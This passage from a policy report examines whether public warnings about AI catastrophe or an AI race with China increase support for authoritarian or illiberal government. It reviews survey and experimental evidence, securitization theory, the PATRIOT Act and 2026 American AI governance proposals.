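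The argument is plausible, because hostility after terrorist attacks extended to people who had nothing to do with them. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about an AI race makes people more prejudiced against Chinese people. Zhang and Dafoe measured views on policy, and the Gallup and RAND surveys covered weapons and leadership. RAND also notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's American app stores in early 2025, so worry about Chinese leadership in AI doesn't make Americans avoid everything Chinese.

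A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups. One would read a warning about AI escaping human control, the second would read the same warning with a passage about racing China, and the third would read neither. Researchers would then measure attitudes toward the Chinese government, people in China and Chinese Americans separately. If only the second group became colder toward Chinese Americans, the cause would be the passage about racing China rather than the warning about AI. If both warned groups did, even a warning that never mentioned China could make people colder toward Chinese Americans.

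*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised experiment in which Chinese internet users were reminded of their country's technological conflict with the United States, including competition in AI. The reminder made them more willing to share personal data. This suggests that national rivalry can weaken people's attachment to privacy even when they aren't told that AI itself is dangerous, though willingness to share data is not a form of prejudice.

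### Fear of AI and fear of losing

In the surveys described above, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 72% were at least fairly concerned about China leading in AI. If both rates held in the same population, at least 45% would have both worries (73 + 72 − 100). This figure is rough because the surveys took place about a year apart and used different scales, but a large overlap is very likely.

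The two fears give people reasons to want different policies, as the table shows.

| Policy | Someone afraid of AI itself | Someone afraid of Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing frontier development | For | Against, unless China also pauses |
| Safety tests that delay new models | For | Against, if the delay is long |
| An agreement with China to limit AI | For | Wary, because China might cheat |
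| Building AI weapons | Against | For |
| Selling fewer advanced chips to China | For, if it slows dangerous projects | For |
| Barring Chinese researchers from American laboratories | No clear reason to support it | For, to prevent spying |

Limits on chip sales are the main policy that people might support out of either fear of catastrophic AI or fear of foreign rivals, so their popularity in a poll is weak evidence of which fear motivates respondents. Excluding researchers by nationality is the clearest example of hostility toward people in the table, and the main reason to support it is rivalry with other countries.

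Technology companies have an interest in whether the public fears AI or China more. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies began using competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Politicians who want safety rules may be tempted to use the same rivalry by saying, for instance, that strict testing will help America win. That would also encourage voters to judge the rules by whether America is ahead.

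Many warnings about AI say both that the technology could kill everyone and that countries are racing to build it. This may be accurate, and a government that wants to slow down has to consider what its rivals will do. But hearing about a race also gives people a reason to think that their own country can't reduce the danger alone. If Shanaah and colleagues' tentative result extends to AI, people who believe this would be the most likely to respond to a warning with hostility toward a minority. Warnings about a race also give people a foreign country to blame, which most warnings about climate change do not.

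## What warnings about AI do to political attitudes

Studies of terrorism, disease and climate change can only suggest how people might react to warnings about AI, but a few researchers have tested such warnings directly. Most of their experiments test the claim's first premise, that AI-risk messages raise fear, and some also measure which policies people want afterwards. No published experiment appears to have tested every step from a warning of catastrophe to authoritarian preferences.

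### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on narratives about catastrophic AI, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, on a different topic for each group: catastrophic risks, present harms such as biased decisions, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

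The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points in the third. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, which would be typical for such a scale, these effects were roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

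Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. This matters for the claim about authoritarianism because governments can commit some of those harms themselves, for instance by spreading misinformation, and people preoccupied with extinction might stop watching for them. The evidence for distraction was weak. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

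This only partly tests the first premise, because a rating of what AI can do measures perceived risk rather than fear. The three experiments together measured 19 outcomes, including feelings toward AI and support for AI governance, but not authoritarian preferences.

Hearing the argument at length may change beliefs more. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded at 50.5% before and 56.9% after. Nine of the 15 people who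 had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which looks more like persuasion than alarm, although the survey didn't measure how anyone felt. The event had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may also have given higher estimates because the speaker had just argued for them.

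### Fearful and hopeful articles

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group, and measured their emotions as well as their beliefs. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

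The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% rated the risk 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The fear readers reported accounted for much of the effect. The effect would have been larger if readers had found the article more credible.

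All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. People who felt more fear were more likely to support the agency. The hopeful article produced less fear, but it may have made up for this by making regulation seem more likely to work. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful tended to support the pause less.

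Roniger's results include fear, so they support the first premise more directly than Hoes and Gilardi's do. They also show that frightened readers wanted more government action. But a regulator and a temporary pause are both intrusive measures, so the study doesn't test whether fear of AI raises authoritarian preferences.

It also used only one article per emotion. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, pointed out that some other property of the articles could have produced the differences. For example, the hopeful article included information about safety work that the fearful one left out. The links between readers' emotions and their policy views are only correlations, as in Renström and Bäck's experiment. Roniger also advises caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

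Warnings about AI can increase support for halting it even when they don't mention extinction. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes two experiments in which information about deceptive uses of AI in elections increased support for stopping AI development altogether. In one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a ban. The information also increased support for strict oversight of AI in elections. People who want a ban for this reason are trying to protect elections, so it would be odd to count their answers as a shift towards favouring authoritarian rule.

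### Warnings about lost jobs

Most people can imagine unemployment more easily than extinction. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) tested whether messages about AI causing unemployment affect people's view of democracy. They began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI mainly replaces human labour were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than those who thought it mainly creates work.

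According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, Europeans surveyed in 2021 gave an average answer of 3.16 on a 5-point scale where higher scores meant expecting job losses. That is only slightly above the midpoint of 3, though ScienceBlog calls it "well above". Europeans leaned slightly towards pessimism before ChatGPT existed.

The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and others read about the opposite. Those who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. A preprint of the same study had reported this pattern in 400 Americans.

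ScienceBlog describes the effect in Britain as "very large" but gives no figure. Researchers usually reserve that label for differences of around one standard deviation or more, which would be several times larger than most effects of threatening messages on political attitudes. The design could have inflated the effect in two ways. The experiments compared bad news with good news, so part of the gap may come from the promise of new jobs raising trust. Participants were also responding to an imagined future, so some may have been predicting how they would feel about democracy during mass unemployment, without trusting it any less today.

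These experiments don't test any of the four premises exactly. They measured trust, and the University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work, says the study did not examine the psychological mechanism. If the result is sound, it suggests that messages about AI could also encourage authoritarian preferences through distrust of democracy rather than fear. That would require people who distrust democracy to want authoritarian rule.

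### Whether distrust leads to authoritarian preferences

People can lose trust in democratic institutions because they want those institutions to be more democratic. A worker who thinks technology companies have captured parliament might want stricter lobbying laws or a referendum on AI. The political scientist Pippa Norris calls such people "critical citizens". Others may lose interest in politics, as suggested by Granulo and colleagues' experiments, which found lower willingness to engage politically. They would be unlikely to campaign for a strongman, but they might not do much to stop one.

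Becher and colleagues' pandemic experiment fits this distinction. Lower satisfaction with a leader reduced satisfaction with democracy but did not reliably increase support for non-democratic rule. However, Kelly (2025), in *Political distrust and preferences for regime type*, concludes that distrust does increase support for authoritarian rule. Kelly used surveys that questioned the same people several times and an experiment with about 5,000 Americans.

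The British surveys covered 59,366 people. When a person's trust in politicians fell by one point on a 7-point scale, their support for a leader "who doesn't bother with parliament or elections" rose by 0.03 points on a 5-point scale. If someone's trust fell by six points, from complete trust to none, their support would therefore be expected to rise by 0.18 points, less than a fifth of the distance between two neighbouring answers. The link was more than twice as strong in the American data, but those came from only two rounds of questions.

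Kelly also tested whether distrust comes before support for a strong leader or the other way round. Distrust seemed to come first, but in the strictest version of the test the estimate was only about 1.8 times its standard error. Kelly marks this result as significant, though it falls slightly short of the usual threshold.

Small effects could add up if distrust lasts. Using data from 83 countries, Kelly estimates that a permanent fall in trust of one standard deviation would eventually lower a country's support for democracy by 11 points out of 100. This assumes that nothing else about the country changes for decades. A single article about AI and jobs is unlikely to lower trust permanently, but years of such articles might, particularly if the jobs did disappear.

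### Automation and populist attitudes

Populist attitudes may also link worry about jobs to support for authoritarian rule. Populists believe a corrupt elite is betraying ordinary people. Some want referendums, which give voters more power, while others want a leader who claims to speak for the people and ignores the courts.

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. Workers who feared automation more had more populist attitudes and wanted higher taxes and more generous government payments.

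To test cause and effect, Golin and Rauh told randomly chosen workers the average automation risk that other people in their occupation had reported. The figure was higher than some workers had guessed and lower than others had. Workers who learned of a risk at least 50 percentage points higher than they had expected raised their preferred average tax rate by 4 points and more than doubled the basic income they wanted the government to pay everyone. Learning of an unexpectedly high risk also made workers more likely to place themselves on the left and less likely to intend to vote. Golin and Rauh present the link with populist attitudes as a correlation, so fear of automation may not have caused those attitudes. Their experiment provides much better evidence that this fear increases demand for a larger welfare state.

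Using AI seems to have different effects from reading that it will take your job. In a master's thesis, Manschein (2023) had some of 752 participants try ChatGPT and others watch a video about it, and found a partial rise in populist attitudes and no effect on support for redistribution. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, found that trying generative AI moved British adults to the left, although they felt no more at risk and had a better opinion of the technology afterwards. If people's politics can change without a rise in perceived risk, researchers can't assume that fear is responsible when a message about AI changes political attitudes.

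A politician's warning about AI can make more people want government action without mobilising them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a pessimistic, balanced or optimistic statement by a fictional politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

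The researchers also invited people to sign a real petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one did not raise it. Only around 3% of participants signed, and just over half of those chose the petition that called for both promoting AI and protecting workers. Each statement ended by promising policies that matched its outlook, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the promised policies. None of these policies was illiberal. They included taxing robots, breaking up large technology companies and spending more on education.

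### Workers whose jobs AI could do

Other research tests whether people in occupations whose tasks AI could perform vote differently, and the results conflict. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?* uses three rounds of the European Social Survey in 26 countries and finds that workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical-right parties. It attributes this to falling political trust and to workers blaming migration for changes that technology caused.

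*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that Western European workers in occupations exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. The proposed reason is that these workers often expect AI to make them more productive and raise their pay, so they see less need for parties that promise protection.

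Differences in the countries studied and in how exposure was measured could explain some of the disagreement. AI may be able to do part of both a translator's job and a software engineer's, yet one may expect to lose work and the other to earn more. The 26-country result comes from interviews held before the release of ChatGPT, when few office workers were probably very afraid of AI, so exposed occupations may have differed politically for other reasons. Many people vote for the radical right because they want less immigration, without wanting to weaken parliament or the courts.

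What people expect AI to do may matter more than what job they have. In November 2023, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026) and grouped them by what they expected AI to do. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and benefit only companies. Compared with people who expected AI to improve workers' skills, this group was more in favour of taxing and regulating AI and of reducing immigration, especially by low-skilled workers.

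Restricting immigration would not stop a company from replacing its staff with software. Its popularity in this group could mean that worry about AI makes people more hostile toward outsiders, or that they see immigrants as competitors for the remaining jobs. It could also reflect views they held long before they thought about AI. The same pessimism about AI went with different politics in different countries. In the United States, people in this group were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while in Canada they were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party.

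### Trust and support for bans

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report on a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing AI development and of banning advanced AI, which is about as severe as AI policy gets. People who perceived greater risks were also more supportive, whereas those who trusted AI companies and their products were less supportive.

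This is a correlation, but it makes sense because a ban works only if officials enforce it competently. Americans who trusted the federal government were also more willing to trade liberty for security after September 11, so trust in government can make people accept illiberal measures as well as intrusive ones. People's views on a ban therefore don't show how much they value democratic institutions.

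Warnings about job losses and catastrophe could have opposite effects on support for a ban. A message about catastrophe raises perceived risk, and people who perceive more risk tend to be more supportive of a ban. If a message about job losses lowers trust in government as well as in democracy, some readers may not trust officials to enforce a ban.

### The missing experiment

To test the claim properly, researchers would have to randomise a warning of AI catastrophe and then measure authoritarian preferences. Several weeks before the warning, they should ask participants about their authoritarian predisposition, their trust in government and their views on courts and elections. Predisposition is especially important because authoritarian people may not see AI as a threat. In a survey of 1,027 Germans, Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022), in *AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!*, found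 that authoritarianism had an ambivalent relationship with attitudes to AI.

Researchers would then randomly assign everyone to one of five kinds of article:

1. a neutral article on a subject unrelated to danger;
2. a warning that AI could escape human control and kill everyone;
3. the same warning, with evidence that companies and politicians are failing to deal with it;
4. the same warning, with a description of safety measures that could work;
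5. a warning of similar severity about an engineered pandemic.

Comparing the plain AI warning with the neutral article tests whether the danger alone has an effect. The version about failing leaders adds a normative threat, which should matter most to people with an authoritarian predisposition if Stenner is right. The version about safety measures tests whether believing people can solve the problem weakens any authoritarian reaction. The pandemic warning tests the third premise, that AI resembles other threats. Different writers should produce at least three versions of each kind of article, so that one unusually vivid paragraph can't produce the result. All of them should be truthful, since researchers would otherwise risk spreading both false beliefs and authoritarian ones. Kelly designed an experiment that raised trust instead of lowering it, partly to avoid this kind of harm.

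Afterwards, participants would rate intrusive and illiberal measures that serve the same purpose, such as these:

| Purpose | Intrusive measure | Illiberal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous AI project | A regulator halts it, and the company can appeal in court | The president halts it, and no court can review the order |
| Finding hidden projects | Inspectors visit large computing clusters | Police secretly search private computers without a warrant |
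| Keeping dangerous information from spreading | A judge blocks the release of one model | The government censors news reports about AI risk |
| Governing during an AI emergency | Congress must renew emergency powers every 60 days | The president postpones the next election |

Participants should rate each measure separately, so that the results would show any rise in support for all restrictions at once. If a warning increased support for only the intrusive measures, the claim would be wrong about that kind of warning. If it increased support for the intrusive measures and the others equally, the claim would be partly right, and the danger would depend on which measures a government offered.

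The questionnaire also needs items that never mention AI, to detect a general shift towards support for authoritarian government. Kelly's survey includes suitable ones, such as whether the government should be able to ignore court rulings that people regard as politically biased. Another is about a strong leader "who gets rid of Congress or elections", which is much harder to misread than a question about bending rules. Researchers should measure fear, anxiety and anger separately, and ask half the participants about their emotions only at the end, in case naming a feeling changes their other answers.

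A month later, everyone would answer the political questions again. Some participants could receive a new article each week in the meantime, to test whether people get used to the warnings or become steadily more alarmed.

The sample would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people in each. In the illustration at the start of this report, the effect of a warning was 0.06 standard deviations, which would require 15.7 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 4,360 people per group. Asking the same political questions beforehand reduces that number, because researchers can adjust for each person's earlier answers. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the requirement falls by 49%, to about 2,220. If a fifth of participants dropped out before the follow-up, a study with five groups would need to recruit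 roughly 13,900 people, only about a fifth more than Battiston and colleagues did.

With that many people, the experiment could typically rule out any increase above about 0.04 standard deviations if the warning had no effect. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, an increase of that size would raise firm support for a strong leader from 15% to about 16%.

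## How public fear could shape what governments do

Even if warnings about AI made many people want illiberal measures, governments would still have to adopt them. In the simplest case, frightened voters demand harsh measures and politicians supply them. Leaders might instead use the fear to win consent for powers they already wanted. Or fear might have little effect on policy, because courts, a divided legislature or industry lobbyists block the measures people want.

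Timing helps to show whether voters are driving policy or leaders are exploiting public fear. In the first case, polls should show support for a measure before officials propose it. In the second, some of the leaders' proposals should date from before the public became afraid.

### How often the public gets what it wants

American voters often fail to get policies that most of them support. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics such as the political scientist Peter Enns replied that middle-income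 and affluent Americans agree on most issues, so average voters often get what they want anyway.

AI policy has followed a similar pattern. Large majorities want safety standards, but Congress has passed little. The November 2026 midterms may change that. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January. Stanton quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, who thinks voters signalled that they are "unhappy about AI". Another professor, Steven Cohen, expects President Trump to veto any regulation that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

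Industry can also stop a bill. Transformer describes the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed the bill. The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

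Lobbying by AI companies is only a limited safeguard against authoritarian government. The companies have a strong reason to fight rules that apply to them, but much less reason to fight surveillance of the public, and some of them sell the equipment for it. Their lobbying could therefore block the intrusive measures most people want without stopping illiberal ones.

### Securitization

Securitization theory, from international relations, describes how leaders can use fear to gain power. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a political leader, declares a threat to the existence of something people value, such as the nation. The leader argues that ordinary procedures are too slow and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or detention without trial. If the audience accepts the argument,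 the leader can break rules that normally apply.

Buzan and colleagues call the leader's declaration a "securitizing move". The move fails if its audience rejects it. That audience may be voters, legislators or generals, so a leader doesn't always need a frightened public. The theory also doesn't depend on whether the threat is real. Buzan and colleagues generally prefer to deal with problems through normal politics, though they accept that a country facing an invasion may not have that choice.

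Other scholars have found weaknesses in the theory. Thierry Balzacq argued that it is hard to test because it says too little about who the audience is and why they agree. Didier Bigo pointed out that police and intelligence agencies often gain power through routine work, such as linking databases, without anyone making a dramatic speech.

On this theory, warning that AI could kill everyone is not enough to securitize it, because someone must also ask for exceptional powers. A scientist who gives that warning and then asks Congress to pass a law on safety testing is asking for normal politics. A president who gave the same warning and then shut down an AI company in defiance of a court would be asking the public to accept exceptional powers. Critics who hear the word "existential" and expect emergency rule overlook this difference.

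Rivalry with China has probably given American officials and companies more political leverage than fear of extinction has. In 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". The Pentagon had already raised its request for AI funding from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But budget requests go through Congress, so even this use of the rivalry is mostly normal politics, despite the talk of war.

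Nathan Sears, a political scientist, found a similar pattern over a longer period. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Sears argued that great powers usually fail to treat dangers to humanity as security emergencies because they worry more about one another. If so, a leader who wants emergency powers over AI would be more likely to get them by warning about a foreign rival than by warning about human extinction.

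### The USA PATRIOT Act

The best-known American example of fear leading to new government powers is the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The law made it easier for the government to tap phones, obtain business records and search homes without telling the occupants until later.

Voters didn't ask for most of what was in the Patriot Act. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks, and Viet Dinh, an assistant attorney general, led the drafting. Some of the ideas were older. The Clinton administration had asked for wider wiretapping powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, but Congress left most of them out of the anti-terrorism law it passed the following year.

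Fear made it hard for legislators to reject or delay the bill. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a version with more safeguards, but shortly before the first vote, House leaders replaced it with one closer to the Senate's bill. The House passed the final version by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate by 98 to 1.

Public opinion was more divided than those votes suggest. Davis and Silver's survey began just after Bush signed the law, and most respondents would not trade civil liberties for security. The only senator to vote against the law, Russ Feingold, won re-election in 2004 by 11 points. One senator's result is weak evidence, but legislators may have overestimated how much voters would punish them for opposing it.

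The public then became less willing to give up liberties. In January 2002, Gallup found that 47% of Americans wanted the government to take every step necessary to prevent terrorism, even if those steps violated their basic civil liberties. By 2011, 25% did.

Many of the powers outlasted that change of opinion. Congress had set 16 sections of the law to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The table shows what happened to some of the best-known powers.

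| Power | Expiry date in the 2001 law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information from criminal wiretaps with intelligence agencies | Yes | Permanent since 2006 |
| Searching a home and telling the occupant later | No | Still in force |
| Wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone in intelligence cases | Yes | Renewed repeatedly, then lapsed in March 2020 |
| Obtaining any business record relevant to a terrorism investigation | Yes | Narrowed in 2015, then lapsed in March 2020 |

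The government used the power over business records to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Judges approved the programme in secret, so neither voters nor most of the people affected could object until Edward Snowden revealed it by leaking secret documents in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it weeks later.

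Officials also used some of the new powers for other purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, examined court reports and found 11,129 requests for delayed-notice search warrants or extensions in the year to September 2013. Of these, 51 (about 0.5%) concerned terrorism, and most were for drug cases.

The PATRIOT Act is therefore a much better example of leaders using fear to get powers they already wanted than of voters demanding those powers. Expiry dates helped opponents by forcing Congress to vote again on some of the powers. But Congress attached the dates to the most disputed powers, which might have faced more resistance even without them.

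Because the law followed an attack rather than a warning, the case is most relevant to what might happen after an AI disaster. In the first weeks, governments would probably adopt powers from proposals that officials already had ready, whatever the public had told pollsters it wanted.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. A few days earlier, Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves.

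Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI looks like securitization, but the task force has done little that is exceptional. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter on 15 October giving it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it discussed no new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting.

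One aim of the White House AI task force is to prevent too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". So far, widespread worry about AI has led to this task force and a request for a report.

The lack of clear limits on the task force is a better reason for concern. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump announced the task force without saying what powers it would have. Its leaders have since warned AI companies that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated", and Stan reports that the Pentagon's representative will build a system for companies to report hacks and other problems.

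A company that ignored the warning might not break any law, but the Federal Trade Commission could investigate it and the Pentagon could stop buying its products. An implied threat like this is harder to challenge in court than a formal order. Congress is more likely than the courts to act as a check, because it can question officials in public and refuse to fund the task force, and the president's opponents will control both houses from January.

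Trump had already given the military a more definite power over AI companies that June. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, a presidential memo bars companies from disabling or changing an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government approves. A company would need permission from the government, its customer, to switch off a model even if it found that the model was behaving dangerously or that soldiers were using it illegally. The memo was meant to speed up military use of AI, so the government took this power without relying on public fear of extinction.

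### Amodei's proposals and the leaked bill

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed principles for a federal law on frontier models. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, let the government or licensed organisations test them, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would also slow both the use of AI to build more capable AI and progress across the industry. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

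The greatest new power would be the government's ability to block a model's release, internal use or even training. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". By the test used earlier for AI policies, this power would be intrusive rather than illiberal as long as a company could challenge a decision before an independent judge.

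Companies could gain power too. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's earlier plan, from September, consisted of rules that would benefit Anthropic. He was especially doubtful about the outside evaluators, arguing that if they worked beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the pay, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If AI companies paid them well, they would depend on the firms they were judging, as the auditor Arthur Andersen depended on the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Karpf concluded that without government enforcement, industry captures this kind of monitoring.

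Amodei's November proposals would partly address this by making testing compulsory, and Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But a legal requirement for evaluators doesn't determine who pays them or where they work next. Anthropic has already adopted some of the practices Amodei wants to require, so compliance would probably cost it less than it would cost its competitors. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside the company.

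In October, *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would restrain the government more. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

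Safety advocates called the bill weak. Yet someone worried about authoritarian government might prefer it to Amodei's later proposals, because officials would need a judge's agreement before acting. The drawback is that a judge might reasonably decide that a danger was serious but not yet imminent, and the company could then release the model.

### State laws and a global framework

Three American states have passed laws that give officials information about frontier AI but much less control over it. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois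 will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Elected legislatures passed all three laws, and the laws' main duties apply to a few large companies. These laws are the clearest sign that concern about AI can lead to regulation without authoritarian government. They don't show that public fear caused the regulation, because legislators also heard from researchers, campaigners and the companies.

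The most ambitious proposal, and the furthest from becoming law, comes from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In November 2026 he called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Thiel's warning about an administrator who uses existential risk to gain sweeping authority seems aimed at proposals like this one. But a Secretary-General can't impose rules on countries, so the danger would depend on what powers governments agreed to give the overseers.

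| Action or proposal | Who gains power | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | The president and security officials | Congress, and courts once there is a formal decision to review |
| Amodei's November proposals | Regulators, licensed testers and perhaps the largest AI companies | Congress when it writes the process, and courts if companies can appeal |
| Leaked Anthropic bill | Federal officials, within narrow limits, and companies freed from some state laws | A judge, before the government blocks a model |
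| New York, California and Illinois laws | State officials and, in Illinois, auditors | State legislatures and courts |
| UN framework | Unknown until countries agree on it | National governments, which can refuse to join |

Of these examples, the task force has the vaguest powers and the weakest formal checks, even though its creators are the most opposed to regulation. Voters therefore can't rely on a government's opposition to strict rules to stop it from abusing AI policy.

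### Whether warnings or silence carry the greater risk

Critics argue that warnings about extinction encourage people to hand control of AI to a small group of officials and companies. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching organisation fast.ai, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if governments license only a few developers to build powerful models, those developers and the officials who supervise them will have far more powerful tools than everyone else, and that enforcing the licences would require surveillance of computing. He thought it safer to let many people study and use the models, so that defenders could keep up with attackers.

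Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They said governments should instead make society more resilient, for example by improving cybersecurity. Their argument depends on AI advancing slowly enough for society to adapt, so someone who expects a sudden disaster will find it much less convincing.

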